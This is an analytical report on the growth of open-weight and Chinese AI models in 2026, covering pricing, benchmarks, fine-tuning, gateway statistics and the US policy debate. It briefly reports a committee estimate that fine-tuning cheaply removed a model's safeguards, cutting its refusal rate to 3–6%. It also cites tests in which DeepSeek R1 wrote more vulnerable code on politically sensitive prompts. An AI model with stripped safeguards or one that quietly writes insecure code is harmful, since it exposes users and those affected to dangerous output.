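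Z.ai's GLM 5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.8 on quality within the margin of error and cost $1.28 per task, compared with $1.94 for Opus 4.8. The saving was much smaller than the difference in token prices. Vercel puts GLM 5.2's price per token at about a fifth of Opus 4.8's, but GLM 5.2 cost two thirds as much per task, which implies that it used about three times as many tokens. Claude Sonnet 5 was about 1.7 times cheaper per token than Opus 4.8 but used 1.9 times as many tokens, so it cost more per task, at $2.09. It also passed only 81% of tasks, compared with 87% for Opus 4.8.

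When two models have the same success rate, there is no break-even loss, so the cheaper one is always the better choice. The Decoder's *Databricks makes Chinese open-source model GLM 5.2 its default coding engine* reports that Databricks concluded this about everyday coding and planned to make GLM 5.2 its developers' regular model. Before the test, its engineers had used the most expensive models by default, although about a quarter of their requests were simple and another 60% were medium difficulty.

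The cost of a task also depends on the harness, the program that supplies a model with files and carries out its commands. Gaba and colleagues ran the same models through different harnesses. A simple one called Pi sent about a third as much text per step as the standard ones, and in some cases the choice of harness more than doubled the cost per task without changing quality. A company might save as much by changing its harness as by moving to an open-weight model.

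Databricks has since updated the benchmark with newer models. Its results up to November include the following, according to Le Fil IA's *En entreprise, la fidélité aux modèles d’IA ne dure que quelques semaines* (2026), a machine-written news summary.

| Model | Weights | Tasks passed | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Closed | 96% | $7.47 |
| Muse Wonder (Meta) | Closed | 95% | $1.53 |
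| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Open | 93% | – |
| GLM 5.3 | Open | 93% | – |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Closed | 89% | $1.62 |
| GPT-6 Luna (OpenAI) | Closed | 89% | $0.05 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Closed | – | $11.97 |

Gemini 3.8 Flash is the extreme case of a misleading token price. Its tokens cost less than a fifth as much as those of Opus 5.5, but it averaged 140 steps per task and ended up about seven times as expensive.

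The break-even formula shows roughly when the expensive models are worth buying. Muse Wonder costs $1.48 more than Luna and passes six percentage points more of the tasks, so L* is about $25. An hour of an engineer's time spent repairing a failed change costs more than that. Between Fable 5.1 and Luna, L* is about $106. Both thresholds are low for professional software work, which helps explain why companies keep paying for expensive models when much cheaper ones pass almost as many tests.

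### Cheap closed models

Some closed models are also cheap. Luna, a closed model, reportedly matched Opus 5.5 on these tasks at about one thirty-second of the cost. If price were all that mattered, such models should have gained traffic alongside the open-weight ones.

Cheap closed models also gained usage to some extent. In July, GPT-5-Nano, the cheapest model in OpenAI's GPT-5 family, accounted for 85% of the volume that OpenAI added on Vercel's gateway. Given the gateway's growth and each developer's share, Nano gained roughly half as many tokens as DeepSeek's models. DeepSeek's V4 Flash cost a sixteenth of the gateway's average and less than half as much as Nano, so the larger gain went to the cheaper product. On OpenRouter, GPT-5.6 Luna held second place in September. Its prices were then close to those of V4 Flash, which DeepSeek had raised in August.

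Anthropic had no comparably cheap model. Its cheapest on Vercel's gateway in July, Claude Haiku 4.5, cost just over two thirds of the average price. Anthropic's customers could switch from Opus to Haiku, but anyone who wanted the cheapest tokens had to go to another company, which could be OpenAI as easily as DeepSeek.

Price doesn't explain some choices, even among closed models. Between late September and early November, Opus 5.5 reportedly rose from 7.2% to 38% of the closed-model tokens on Databricks' gateway, although Luna passed as many of the benchmark's tasks for a small fraction of the cost. The benchmark covers one company's code, and customers may have found Opus better at work the benchmark doesn't test. They may also have trusted a flagship model more, or had little time to try alternatives.

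Openness may matter mainly through its effect on prices. If DeepSeek raises the price of V4.1 Flash, customers can buy the same model from another host, whereas if OpenAI raises the price of Luna, they have to pay it or change models. Competition from open-weight models may also have pushed closed developers to charge less. *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI counters* (Riley, 2026) reports that OpenAI brought out two cheaper GPT-6 models on the day Anthropic released Opus 5.5. But the two companies also compete with each other, so the price cuts don't show how much of the pressure came from open-weight models.

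A stricter test of whether openness itself attracts customers would compare an open-weight and a closed model with the same price, quality and availability. If customers preferred the open-weight one, price could not be the reason. GPT-5.6 Luna and V4 Flash are close in price, and on OpenRouter the newer version of V4 Flash had almost as much traffic as Luna in early September. The comparison is rough, because the older version of V4 Flash had additional traffic and the two models may differ in quality. Still, it gives no sign that customers avoided Luna because it was closed.

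Low prices are a good explanation of which models gained the most tokens, but a weaker one of why the gains came in 2026. Cheap open-weight models were already on sale in late 2025, when their share of OpenRouter's tokens had levelled off at about a third. For customers to move much more work to them, either the price difference had to grow or the models had to start succeeding at tasks they used to fail.

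## The view that open models became good enough

On this view, low prices mattered only once open-weight models could do the work. In 2025 these models were good enough for casual uses such as roleplay, but customers used closed models for most programming. In 2026 open-weight models began to succeed at long agentic tasks, which use most tokens, and their share of all tokens jumped.

The 2025 data fit the first part of this account. Aubakirova and colleagues found that roleplay accounted for more than half of open-weight tokens on OpenRouter, and programming for 15% to 20%. Closed models' share of roleplay tokens fell from about 70% in May 2025 to 42% late in the year. Programming grew from 11% of all tokens to over half, and closed models still handled most of it. Open-weight models also tend to filter less content, so quality may not be the only reason they did well in roleplay.

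### How a threshold moves traffic

The break-even formula from the previous section can be rearranged to give the success rate that an open-weight model needs. With the same example prices of $1.00 per task for the closed model and $0.10 for the open-weight one, a buyer should choose the open-weight model if

p > q − $0.90/L

where p and q are the success rates of the open-weight and closed models, and L is the loss from a failure. If a failure costs $10 and the closed model never fails, the threshold is 91%. Once the open-weight model succeeds more often than that, no improvement in the closed model's success rate can justify the higher price. Against a closed model that succeeds 95% of the time, 86% is enough. An open-weight model that succeeds 85% of the time therefore gets none of this buyer's tasks, and one that succeeds 87% of the time gets all of them. Further improvement saves the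 buyer money but brings no more traffic, because there is none left to move.

Small improvements in reliability matter more in long tasks. If an agent has to get every step right, and errors are independent, its chance of completing n steps is the success rate per step raised to the power n. A model that gets 98% of steps right completes a five-step task 90% of the time, but a fifty-step task only 36% of the time. At 99.9% per step, the figures are 99.5% and 95%, which makes the long task practical. Real agents can notice and correct some mistakes, so the effect is less extreme, but it explains how a model can be useful for chat for a year before it is useful for agentic work. Agentic tasks also use far more tokens, so open models' token share rises much more when they become good enough for agentic work than when they become good enough for chat.

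Buyers lose different amounts when a model fails, and they test new models at different times, so total traffic shifts more gradually than any one buyer's. But a large buyer can shift a lot of traffic at once. In late June 2026 the chief executive of Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, said it had cut its AI spending nearly in half while usage kept growing. According to CXM (2026), Coinbase changed its staff's default models, sending routine tasks to open-weight models including GLM 5.2 and Kimi 2.7 and keeping expensive models for harder jobs. Engineers could still choose any model. Coinbase also raised its reuse of cached input from 5% to 60%, which saved about as much as changing models.

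Open-weight models also moved closer to the best models on benchmarks. Tunguz calculates that the best open-weight model's score rose from 47.5% of the top score in the first thirteen weeks of his data to 70.9% in the last thirteen. The Databricks test described earlier found no clear difference in quality between GLM 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.8 on everyday coding.

### The launches of GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3

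Z.ai and Moonshot designed these two models for long agentic tasks, and both quickly gained traffic on Vercel's gateway.

| | GLM 5.2 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | 16 June 2026 | 16 July 2026 |
| Growth in daily tokens | About 50 times by the end of June | Tripled between launch week and the last week of July |
| Rank by tokens | 11th in the last week of June | 8th on the last full day of July |
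| Share of tokens in its model family | 76% for all of June | 82% in the last week of July |

The two growth rates are not comparable because GLM's is measured from its first day, when almost nobody had switched, while K3's is measured from a full week of use. GLM's share of its family is more informative. It reached 76% for the month, even though the model was available for only half the month. Vercel notes that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, previously the fastest model to replace its predecessors on the gateway, did not reach a similar share until its second month.

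K3 received relatively few requests, but they were very long. It used about twelve times as many tokens per request as K2.5, and by the end of July its requests were as long as those to Claude Opus 4.8. If requests to the older Kimi models were all as short as K2.5's, K3 handled about 28% of Kimi requests in the last week of July but processed 82% of Kimi tokens. Customers evidently gave it agentic work from the start, which is the kind of work that proponents of this view believe open-weight models had become able to do.

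Vercel describes the demand for K3 as "new rather than diverted", but it compares K3 only with older Kimi models, so some of the work could still have moved from other developers' models.

There is little sign that the work on the two open-weight models, GLM and K3, came from Anthropic. Anthropic's share of spending rose from 61% in June to 65% in July, helped by Claude Fable 5, which returned on 1 July after US export controls had taken it offline for almost three weeks. Fable 5 accounted for 13.2% of July's spending. Total spending on the gateway grew by 37%, so spending on Claude grew by about 17% even without Fable 5. Some customers may have replaced Claude with GLM or K3, but new spending on Claude more than made up for any loss. Much of the work on GLM and K3 was probably new to the gateway or came from developers other than Anthropic.

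### Growth at higher prices

Growth in cheap tokens fits both this view and the price view. When DeepSeek V4 Flash gains traffic, customers may have discovered that it is good enough, or they may have already known that and decided to save money. GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3 are a better test because both cost more than eleven times as much per token as DeepSeek's models. Customers who paid that much more when they could easily have switched presumably wanted something that DeepSeek's models couldn't do well enough.

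The open-weight share of spending on Vercel's gateway rose to 8.6% in July. Total spending also grew, so spending on open-weight models roughly tripled in dollars. Moonshot's share of all spending quadrupled to 2.3%. The combined share of the four largest closed developers fell to 89%, after staying at or above 93% for the previous seven months.

The average price customers paid per open-weight token also rose by about 50% between June and July, while the number of open-weight tokens nearly doubled. Low prices alone would not produce both increases. The price per open-weight token equals the gateway's average price multiplied by S/T, the ratio of spend share to token share. S/T rose from about 0.13 to 0.24, while the gateway's average price fell by 13.6%.

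In August, the open-weight share of spending rose again, to 14%, but S/T hardly changed and the gateway's average price fell by 23.2%. The average open-weight token therefore became about a fifth cheaper, even though DeepSeek raised the price of V4 Flash that month, so customers must have sent a larger share of their open-weight traffic to the cheapest models. This makes August's rise from 36% to 56% of tokens, the largest monthly rise in Vercel's record, weaker evidence of improved quality than July's smaller rise.

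Price still matters for expensive open-weight models. GLM 5.2 was far cheaper per token than Opus 4.8, so its customers may have chosen the cheapest model that could do demanding work, as the price view predicts. K3's use is harder to explain by price because its prices are much closer to Opus's, but it accounts for at most 2.3% of spending. The two views are partly compatible, since this view explains how the set of adequate models grew, which the price view takes as given.

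The spending figures may overstate the growth. Vercel uses list prices, so it would count free launch credits as spending. A developer's share of spending also rises when its model uses more tokens to finish the same task, as GLM 5.2 did in Databricks' test.

Usage in 2025 also suggests that a low price is not enough to attract much traffic. Aubakirova and colleagues compared each model's average cost per token with its total usage and found almost no relationship. A 10% lower price was associated with only 0.5% to 0.7% more usage. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost about 38 times as much per token as Qwen 2 7B Instruct, a small open-weight model, and had roughly 9,000 times the usage. Comparing different models understates how much customers care about price, because better models usually cost more, so these figures don't show what would happen if a developer cut the price of a particular model.

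### Which customers stay

If customers choose a model because it solves a problem, some of them should keep using it. Aubakirova and colleagues tested this on OpenRouter by grouping users by the month they first used a given model, then measuring the percentage of each group that used it in later months. Users who stopped and later came back counted as retained, so the percentage could rise as well as fall.

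Most groups of users shrank quickly, but a few early ones did not. Among users who started with Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025 or Gemini 2.5 Pro in June 2025, about 40% were still active five months later. *The Cinderella “Glass Slipper” Effect* (Aubakirova, 2025) reports slightly different figures for the same groups, almost 35% for Gemini after five months and roughly 40% for Claude after four. Users who started with either model in the autumn left much faster.

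Her explanation is that developers try each new model on problems that earlier models couldn't solve. When one works, they build their software around it and have little reason to switch. People who try the model later have usually solved their main problem with another model or are still looking. *The AI Colander* (Tunguz, 2026) estimates that business software keeps about 90% of its customers for five months and a typical mobile game keeps a few percent. For AI models, the share ranges from high single digits to about 40%.

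The data can't confirm this explanation. OpenRouter's logs record that a user came back, but not which problem the model solved. The first people to try a model may keep coming back simply because they are more active developers. Retention also counts a user who sends one request in the fifth month the same as one who sends millions.

Both of these loyal groups used closed models. Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model from Meta, had no group of users that stayed, and neither did Google's closed Gemini 2.0 Flash. Aubakirova argues that both models entered a "good-enough" market, in which many models could do the same work and none stood out. DeepSeek's early groups were unstable too, though some users returned after two or three months. Aubakirova and colleagues think these users had tried other models and found DeepSeek better for their work, but changes in price or availability could also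 explain their return.

This evidence suggests that a closed model that first solves a hard problem may keep much of that work even after open-weight models catch up. Open-weight models should then grow fastest in new work and in tasks that several models can already do, where users have little reason to be loyal to any of them. Vercel's first index found a similar pattern. Open-weight models were gaining traffic, but customers showed "no loyalty to specific labs", and high-volume workloads used more than 30 models on average.

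### A half-life of six weeks

Cawley reports that AI models on Vercel's gateway had a half-life of six weeks by November 2026, and that most traffic went to models less than two months old. If a model's traffic halved every six weeks, a quarter of it would remain after twelve weeks and about 8% after five months.

If the half-life refers to a model's own tokens, customers are moving work elsewhere. But if it refers to the model's share of all tokens, that share could halve without customers moving anything, because total volume is growing. Vercel's total volume grew by 59% in July. At that rate it would grow by almost 90% in six weeks, and a model whose customers all stayed and sent the same amount of work would fall to about 53% of its original share.

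A short half-life is also compatible with 40% of users staying for five months. The 40% figure describes the most loyal groups on OpenRouter in 2025, not typical users on Vercel's gateway a year later. Users can keep returning to an old model while sending most of their tokens to a new one. A customer who upgrades from GLM 5.2 to GLM 5.3 leaves the older model but is still using a Z.ai model.

A model's traffic can stay stable while its customers change. When Claude Fable 5 returned in July, its daily volume was almost exactly the same as before the suspension, but nine in ten of the teams that used it that month were new to it. The model had been available for only four days in June, so most of July's users would probably have been new in any case.

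### Trials or regular use

A surge after launch may only mean that many people are trying a new model. Vercel's data on GLM 5.2 partly support this objection. In the two weeks after launch, the model's number of customers grew far faster than its token use, so average use per customer fell, as one would expect if many teams were running small tests.

Open-weight models as a whole show the opposite pattern. In June, about one in eight of Vercel's enterprise customers ran one in production, while open-weight models processed 29% of all tokens on the gateway. If most of the traffic came from trials, it would likely be spread across many customers using few tokens each. The comparison is imperfect because the token figure includes smaller customers, but it suggests that a minority of customers used these models heavily.

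Aubakirova and colleagues also found that usage gains from earlier releases, such as DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, lasted beyond the first weeks, which they take as a sign of real production use. Tunguz finds that each cluster of open-weight launches on OpenRouter raised token use to a new plateau. Trials could also produce a plateau if new models arrived often enough to attract testers as interest in the previous ones faded. Total traffic can't rule this out, but customers who were only testing would have little reason to keep sending more work to open-weight models for months.

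The evidence of lasting use is better for GLM. Z.ai's share of spending kept growing in July, after the first two weeks of testing and after Fable 5 had returned as an alternative. Databricks planned to make GLM 5.2 its developers' regular model. By early September GLM 5.2 had dropped out of OpenRouter's ten most-used models, but two versions of its successor, GLM 5.3, were on the list. Curiosity alone would not easily explain two places in the top ten almost three months later, though customers who were only curious about GLM 5.2 might have tried GLM 5.3 too.

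The evidence for K3 is weaker. Its tokens tripled within July, but two weeks is too short to distinguish regular use from an extended trial, and it was not in OpenRouter's top ten in September. Moonshot still had its own entry in Databricks' index in early November, so some businesses were still using its models more than three months after K3's launch. A better test would be to measure how many tokens the teams that adopted K3 in July still sent to Kimi models several months later.

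## The view that customers want control of the model

Some companies might choose an open-weight model even if a closed one were as cheap and as good, because they want to decide what the model learns, where it runs, when it changes and how long they can use it. Mozilla urges companies to be "owners, not renters", and Fireworks (2026), the inference host, made a similar case when it announced new funding in July. Its chief executive, Lin Qiao, contrasted a future in which "intelligence belongs to a few big labs, and everyone else rents it" with one in which each company builds models around knowledge that only it has.

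Fireworks sells customised models and Mozilla campaigns for open technology, so both have a stake in the argument. But critics of Chinese models agree with part of it. The House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) spent seven months investigating why American companies use these models, and named customisation as one reason, along with low cost and near-frontier performance.

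### Fine-tuning on private data

A general model isn't trained on how a particular company sorts its support cases or writes its code. The company can explain this in every request and pay for the extra tokens each time, or it can fine-tune the model to build this information into the weights.

Adjusting every weight takes a lot of memory and produces a new file as large as the original. Fireworks AI sells a cheaper method called low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small correction. If W is a table of weights with d rows and k columns, the customised model uses

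W′ = W + BA

where B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and r is small. With d = k = 4,096 and r = 16, W contains about 16.8 million numbers, while B and A together contain 131,072, or 0.8% as many. A host can keep one copy of the base model in memory and apply a different correction for each customer, so customers with their own versions can still share hardware.

The computing needed to modify even a large model can be cheap. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), the committees' report estimates that it cost $4,400 to weaken the safeguards of Z.ai's newest open-weight model, cutting its refusal rate from about 95% to between 3% and 6%. Weakening safeguards is a misuse of the freedom to modify models that businesses want, and a business project may cost more.

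Collecting good examples and testing the result can easily cost more than the computing. The company also has to repeat much of this work when it moves to a better base model, because a correction trained for one set of weights doesn't fit another.

### Where the data goes

Self-hosting keeps a company's text under its own control. Renting a model from a host in a chosen country is easier, but the customer relies on the host's contract and local law. The law also limits where some work can be processed. Mozilla counts 47 countries that restrict foreign processing of critical workloads.

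Privacy on dedicated hardware is expensive at low volumes. The 284 billion parameters of DeepSeek V4 Flash take up 284 gigabytes at 8 bits each, which is more than three 80-gigabyte chips can hold, and processing requests takes further memory. If a company rents eight such chips at $3 an hour each, it pays $576 a day, however little it uses them. At Doubleword's prices of $0.09 per million input tokens and $0.18 per million output tokens, the same money would buy about 5.5 billion tokens, assuming five input tokens for every output token. A company that needs fewer tokens than that each day pays more for dedicated hardware, even before it pays anyone to maintain the system.

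Closed models can also meet many privacy requirements. Mozilla notes that closed services come with SOC 2 (a security audit), support for HIPAA (the US health-privacy law) and zero data retention. A hospital that mainly wants to satisfy its auditors may find a closed service easier than running an open-weight model on its own servers.

### A version that stays the same

The developer of a closed model can change or retire it, but downloaded weights stay the same. This matters to a company that has fine-tuned a model or spent months testing it for a regulated task. When DeepSeek replaced V4 Flash with V4.1 Flash in September, other hosts could keep selling the old version.

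A model's output depends on more than its weights. The same model may answer differently after a host lowers the numerical precision or updates its software. To prevent this, a customer has to run the model itself or rent a dedicated deployment, hardware that the host reserves for one customer. A customer that keeps the same model for stability misses out on better and cheaper ones. Most large teams on Vercel's gateway don't seem to want that stability, given how often they change models.

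### Access that a supplier cannot withdraw

The suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 showed customers how suddenly they could lose a model. A company that has downloaded an open-weight model can keep using it even if the developer changes the terms for newer versions, as IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) points out.

A company can keep the model it has, but it has no such guarantee for future versions. According to the committees, some new Chinese licences require certain large businesses to agree separate terms with the developer, and the Chinese government has reportedly discussed keeping its best models from users abroad. American policy could also slow new releases. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months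 to at least twelve if it loses all access to computing overseas.

Guaranteed access to a model is worth more when the model is harder to replace. DoorDash, the food-delivery company, told the committees that replacing one Chinese model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could switch away from most of its other uses almost immediately. Guaranteed access is worth almost nothing for a model that the company can replace in an afternoon. If replacing an embedded model would cost $200,000, and a closed model had a 5% chance of disappearing in any year, guaranteed access would be worth about $10,000 a year.

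### Customised models in use

Fireworks has published the largest figure for customisation. Lambert reports that the company said in early November that it was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day on customers' customised models, more than six times the mid-June total for OpenRouter's ten largest developers.

The Fireworks figure is hard to reconcile with what the company said earlier. In July, Fireworks said that its whole platform processed "more than 40 trillion" tokens a day and that 95% of its tokens, or about 38 trillion a day, came from specialised models. Lambert reports that traffic on customised models had more than doubled since the summer, which would put it above 76 trillion by November if the July figure measured the same thing. The July category was probably broader, perhaps including models that Fireworks had specialised itself. If so, customers' own versions accounted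 for at most about half of its traffic in the summer.

Fireworks' revenue suggests that price matters to these customers too. It passed $1 billion a year in July, or about $0.07 per million tokens. That is less than the lowest price for V4 Flash input mentioned earlier, so much of the traffic probably uses small models or cached input. A company may fine-tune a small model to own the result, or because a small model that has learned one task well is cheaper than a large one. Fireworks advertises both benefits, and the token count doesn't show how much usage is due to each.

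Three companies described their use of Chinese models to the committees, which chose them as examples of what they see as a risk. According to Bot Mutiny and IANS:

- Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. Another, which Airbnb fine-tuned, summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day.
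- Anysphere built Composer 2, the main model in its Cursor coding platform, on a base model from Moonshot. Customers learned this only after an independent developer identified the base.
- DoorDash has approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families on which it spent at least $5,000 each in computing and serving costs.

Airbnb and Anysphere are good evidence that customers want control of the model. Airbnb got a model suited to its own support cases without sending those cases to Alibaba, and Anysphere could sell its version under its own name. The DoorDash figure is weaker evidence, because $5,000 is a low threshold for a large company and some of the 25 may be little more than trials. None of these numbers measures how much fine-tuning improved the results.

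Some companies may not need to customise a model. The chief executive of DevRev, which makes customer-support software, says open-weight and frontier models showed "almost the same accuracy and precision" on enterprise tasks in a benchmark DevRev designed itself (Gillin, 2026, *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI*). If the result holds more widely, many companies can use open-weight models as they are, and quality and price explain their choice better than control does.

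Many modified models are also available for download. According to Constellation Research, Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, has counted more than 151,000 models derived from Qwen, with roughly 180 to 210 new ones appearing each day in the first seven months of 2026. But the count includes compressed copies as well as fine-tuned models, and it doesn't measure how many people use them.

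### What developers report

SlashData's *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%* describes a survey that the research firm ran with Mozilla in May 2026. The survey covered 1,494 developers who were adding AI to their applications. Of these, 79% used open models and 71% used closed ones. Half used both, 29% used only open models, and 21% used only closed ones.

Among developers who used open models, 51% ran them in production, compared with 63% for closed models. Multiplying these rates by the adoption rates suggests that about 40% of all the developers ran an open model in production and 45% ran a closed one, even though more developers used open models overall.

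Mozilla also reports which problems developers had with open models, from 1,411 responses.

| Challenge | Share of developers |
|---|---|
| High infrastructure or computing costs | 27% |
| Security, privacy or compliance concerns | 26% |
| Ongoing maintenance and updates | 24% |
| Complexity of deployment, hosting or scaling | 23% |
| Lack of specialised support | 22% |
| Difficulty fine-tuning or customising | 18% |
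| Model performance not good enough | 17% |
| No major challenges | 12% |

At this sample size, each figure has a margin of error of at least two percentage points, so the true order of the top few could easily be different. The gap between infrastructure costs and poor performance is too large to be due to chance. Compliance concerns varied most across regions, from 18% in Greater China to 39% in South Asia.

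These answers complicate the view that customers want control. Mozilla says that buyers prioritise licensing terms (31%) and ownership (26%), and that cost and privacy are developers' top reasons for choosing a model. But the control that developers say they want also brings the most common obstacles, which SlashData calls "the burden of owning the stack": paying for the hardware, keeping the data secure and maintaining the system.

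Among 954 professional developers, the production rate for closed models rose from 54% at small businesses to 73% at large enterprises, while the rate for open models stayed between 53% and 57%. Large companies tend to have more private data and stricter rules about it, so if control were a strong motive and they could act on it, their rate for open models should be clearly higher than that of small businesses. SlashData concludes that the tools for running open models are inadequate and that money alone doesn't solve the problem. Alternatively, large companies may already get enough control from closed services.

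Many companies avoid the burden by paying a host. According to Mozilla research reported by Business Standard (2026), AI projects reach production 67% of the time with support from an established vendor and 33% when a company does everything itself. Companies that build alone may take on harder projects, so the support may not account for the whole difference. The difference is consistent with Constellation Research's prediction that businesses will adopt open-weight models faster than they adopt self-hosting.

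### How much control a gateway customer gets

The main objection to this view is that the customers behind the best-documented growth got little control. Vercel's monthly series covers only four developers, all of which serve their own models. When a customer uses DeepSeek's service through Vercel's gateway, DeepSeek receives the customer's text, chooses the hardware, and decides which version of the model to run.

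| How the customer gets the model | Fine-tuning | Choice of data location | Fixed version | If the developer withdraws the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model from its developer or a licensed cloud | If the seller offers it, without the weights | Regions the seller offers | Until the seller changes it | The customer loses it |
| Open-weight model from its developer | If the developer offers it | Locations the developer offers | Until the developer changes it | The customer can move to another host |
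| Open-weight model from an independent host | If the host offers it | Any country with a suitable host | While a host offers it | Hosts can keep selling it |
| Open-weight model on the customer's own hardware | Yes | Yes | Yes | The customer can keep running it |

The main advantage of an open-weight model over a closed service is that customers can run the same model elsewhere. This matters little to an application that can switch to a different model by editing one line. Customers who cared most about where their data went would have been among the least likely to send it to DeepSeek's own service, yet DeepSeek made the largest gains on the gateway between April and July.

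Vercel's series can't completely rule out the desire for control as a reason for open-weight growth. The series may leave out models run by independent hosts, so a customer who moved from Moonshot's own service to an American host for more control could reduce the published open-weight share. The desire for control explains deployments like Airbnb's much better than it explains growth on the gateway, and gateway counts don't include self-hosted traffic.

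### Chinese-built models and the US debate over a ban

Most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, and running them on American servers removes only some of the risks that critics see. The committees accept that Airbnb's arrangement substantially reduces the chance of user data going straight to China, but it does not fix faults in the model itself. Just Security, a law and policy site, cites tests by the security company CrowdStrike in which DeepSeek's R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe vulnerabilities when prompts mentioned topics that are politically sensitive in China. A company could fine-tune such a model without noticing the problem.

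The committees also object to how Chinese developers built their models. They cite federal findings that major developers used fraudulent accounts to collect output from American models and copy their abilities, a practice called distillation. They compare the spread of these models to the spread of Huawei's network equipment, which Congress later funded a $5 billion program to remove. The comparison is imperfect, because DoorDash could replace most of its models almost at once. It fits better when a product contains a model under another name, as Cursor does, because buyers may not know the model is there to remove.

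US officials have considered restrictions several times. *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (Axios, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department circulated draft rules against Chinese open models in summer 2025, but officials who feared stifling innovation blocked these and other proposals. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 an interagency panel approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies to the Entity List, which restricts American exports to listed companies, but the administration held off.

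The launch of Kimi K3 in July revived the idea of a ban on Chinese models. Tom's Hardware describes a draft order that would make American companies liable for security breaches involving Chinese models they host. Critics, including the White House adviser David Sacks, said a ban would hurt innovation and hand the market to the leading American labs. The Decoder, citing the New York Times, reports that the administration also discussed sanctions and barring American cloud companies from doing business with the Chinese developers, but backed off after Silicon Valley objected. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October there was still no blanket ban, and the government had not added the developers to the Entity List over distillation.

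The government did restrict its own use. An order dated 24 July and published on 20 October requires federal civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove them from their systems, though agencies can request exceptions. According to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026), it also covers outside products "developed using DeepSeek implementations", so it may apply even to a modified version supplied under another name. China's commerce ministry called the order discriminatory and accused Washington of stretching the idea of national security (Xinhua, *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies*, 2026). In November the House committees went further, proposing to bar Chinese-developed models from federal contract work and high-risk functions in critical infrastructure.

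A broader ban would be hard to enforce because nobody can recall downloaded weights, but it could still stop most businesses from using them. A government could make hosting illegal or too risky, and customers who rely on American hosts would then need their own hardware or a different model. A company with its own servers would also have to obey a law against using the model. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* argues instead for testing every model, American or Chinese, and allowing it onto the market only if it passes.

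## The view that the figures overstate the shift

Sceptics accept that open-weight models process most of the tokens on some gateways, but doubt that the same is true of AI use as a whole. Gateways attract customers who compare prices and switch models easily, and most first-party traffic doesn't pass through them. Free offers also inflate some of the counts. If the sceptics are right, the other three views explain a shift that happened mainly in one part of the market.

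### Who uses a gateway

A company that has settled on one developer's model can open an account with that developer. A gateway is more useful to customers who want to compare models or change them often. Sacra's *OpenRouter pivoting to brokerage economics* likens OpenRouter to a high-volume exchange, where software developers compare prices and switch.

Customers of gateways such as OpenRouter may care more about price than about whether a model's weights are open. In September 2025 a closed model, xAI's Grok Code Fast, led OpenRouter's rankings with 1.06 trillion tokens. TBPN Digest's *Grok Code Fast dominates OpenRouter but the data flatters xAI* (2025) attributes the model's lead to price-sensitive, high-volume work. It also reports that only 5% of Anthropic's API revenue came through OpenRouter, so the rankings were weak evidence of how Anthropic's customers behaved. If gateway customers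 mainly look for cheap models, they would have moved to open-weight ones in 2026 sooner than other customers.

Activant Capital's *Inference is Accelerating* (2026) challenges the idea that OpenRouter's customers look for value. The investment firm found that a model's intelligence ranking predicted how many tokens it processed on OpenRouter, but its combination of price and quality did not. However, DeepSeek's inexpensive V4 Flash was one of the two most-used models at the time, and more recent data also fit a move to cheaper models. EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026) reports that in a four-week comparison in autumn 2026, OpenRouter's customers bought 39% more tokens for about the same money.

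Most people who use closed models never go through a gateway. OpenAI has more than a billion active users and two million business customers. Rijo (2026) reports in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* that Google's Gemini app passed a billion monthly users in October 2026. Rijo also cites an estimate by the market research firm Comscore that ChatGPT and Gemini together received 80% of the prompts Americans sent to seven leading assistants in June.

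Chat uses few tokens per request, but coding subscriptions can use many. OpenAI said in spring 2026 that Codex, its coding agent, had more than two million weekly users. Activant cites a report that Meta's employees used 73.7 trillion tokens in 30 days, or about 2.5 trillion a day. That is about two fifths of what OpenRouter's ten largest developers processed in mid-June. The employees tracked their use on a leaderboard called "Claudeonomics", which suggests that much of this use was of Anthropic's closed models.

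### Gateway volumes beside Google's and OpenAI's

Google reports quarterly how many tokens its model APIs process, and OpenAI does so occasionally. Both give the number per minute, so multiplying by 1,440 gives tokens per day. The totals include requests that software sends to the models but exclude chat apps.

OpenAI (2025) reported a volume of 6 billion tokens a minute at its developer conference in October 2025, and its figure had risen to more than 15 billion by April 2026. Pichai (2026), in *Q2 2026 earnings call*, put Google's volume at about 22 billion tokens a minute in July, and Rijo reports that it had reached nearly 32 billion by late October. *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (Yicai Global, 2026) gives OpenRouter's weekly totals for November 2025 and November 2026.

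| Traffic | Date | Published figure | Trillion tokens a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's APIs | Third quarter of 2025 | 7 billion a minute | 10.1 |
| OpenAI's API | October 2025 | 6 billion a minute | 8.6 |
| OpenRouter | Week to 24 November 2025 | 7.18 trillion a week | 1.0 |
| OpenAI's APIs | By April 2026 | Over 15 billion a minute | Over 21.6 |
| OpenRouter, ten largest developers | Mid-June 2026 | About 6 trillion a day | 6 |
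| Google's APIs | 22 July 2026 | About 22 billion a minute | 31.7 |
| Google's APIs | 28 October 2026 | Nearly 32 billion a minute | 46 |
| OpenRouter | Week to 22 November 2026 | 210 trillion a week | 30 |

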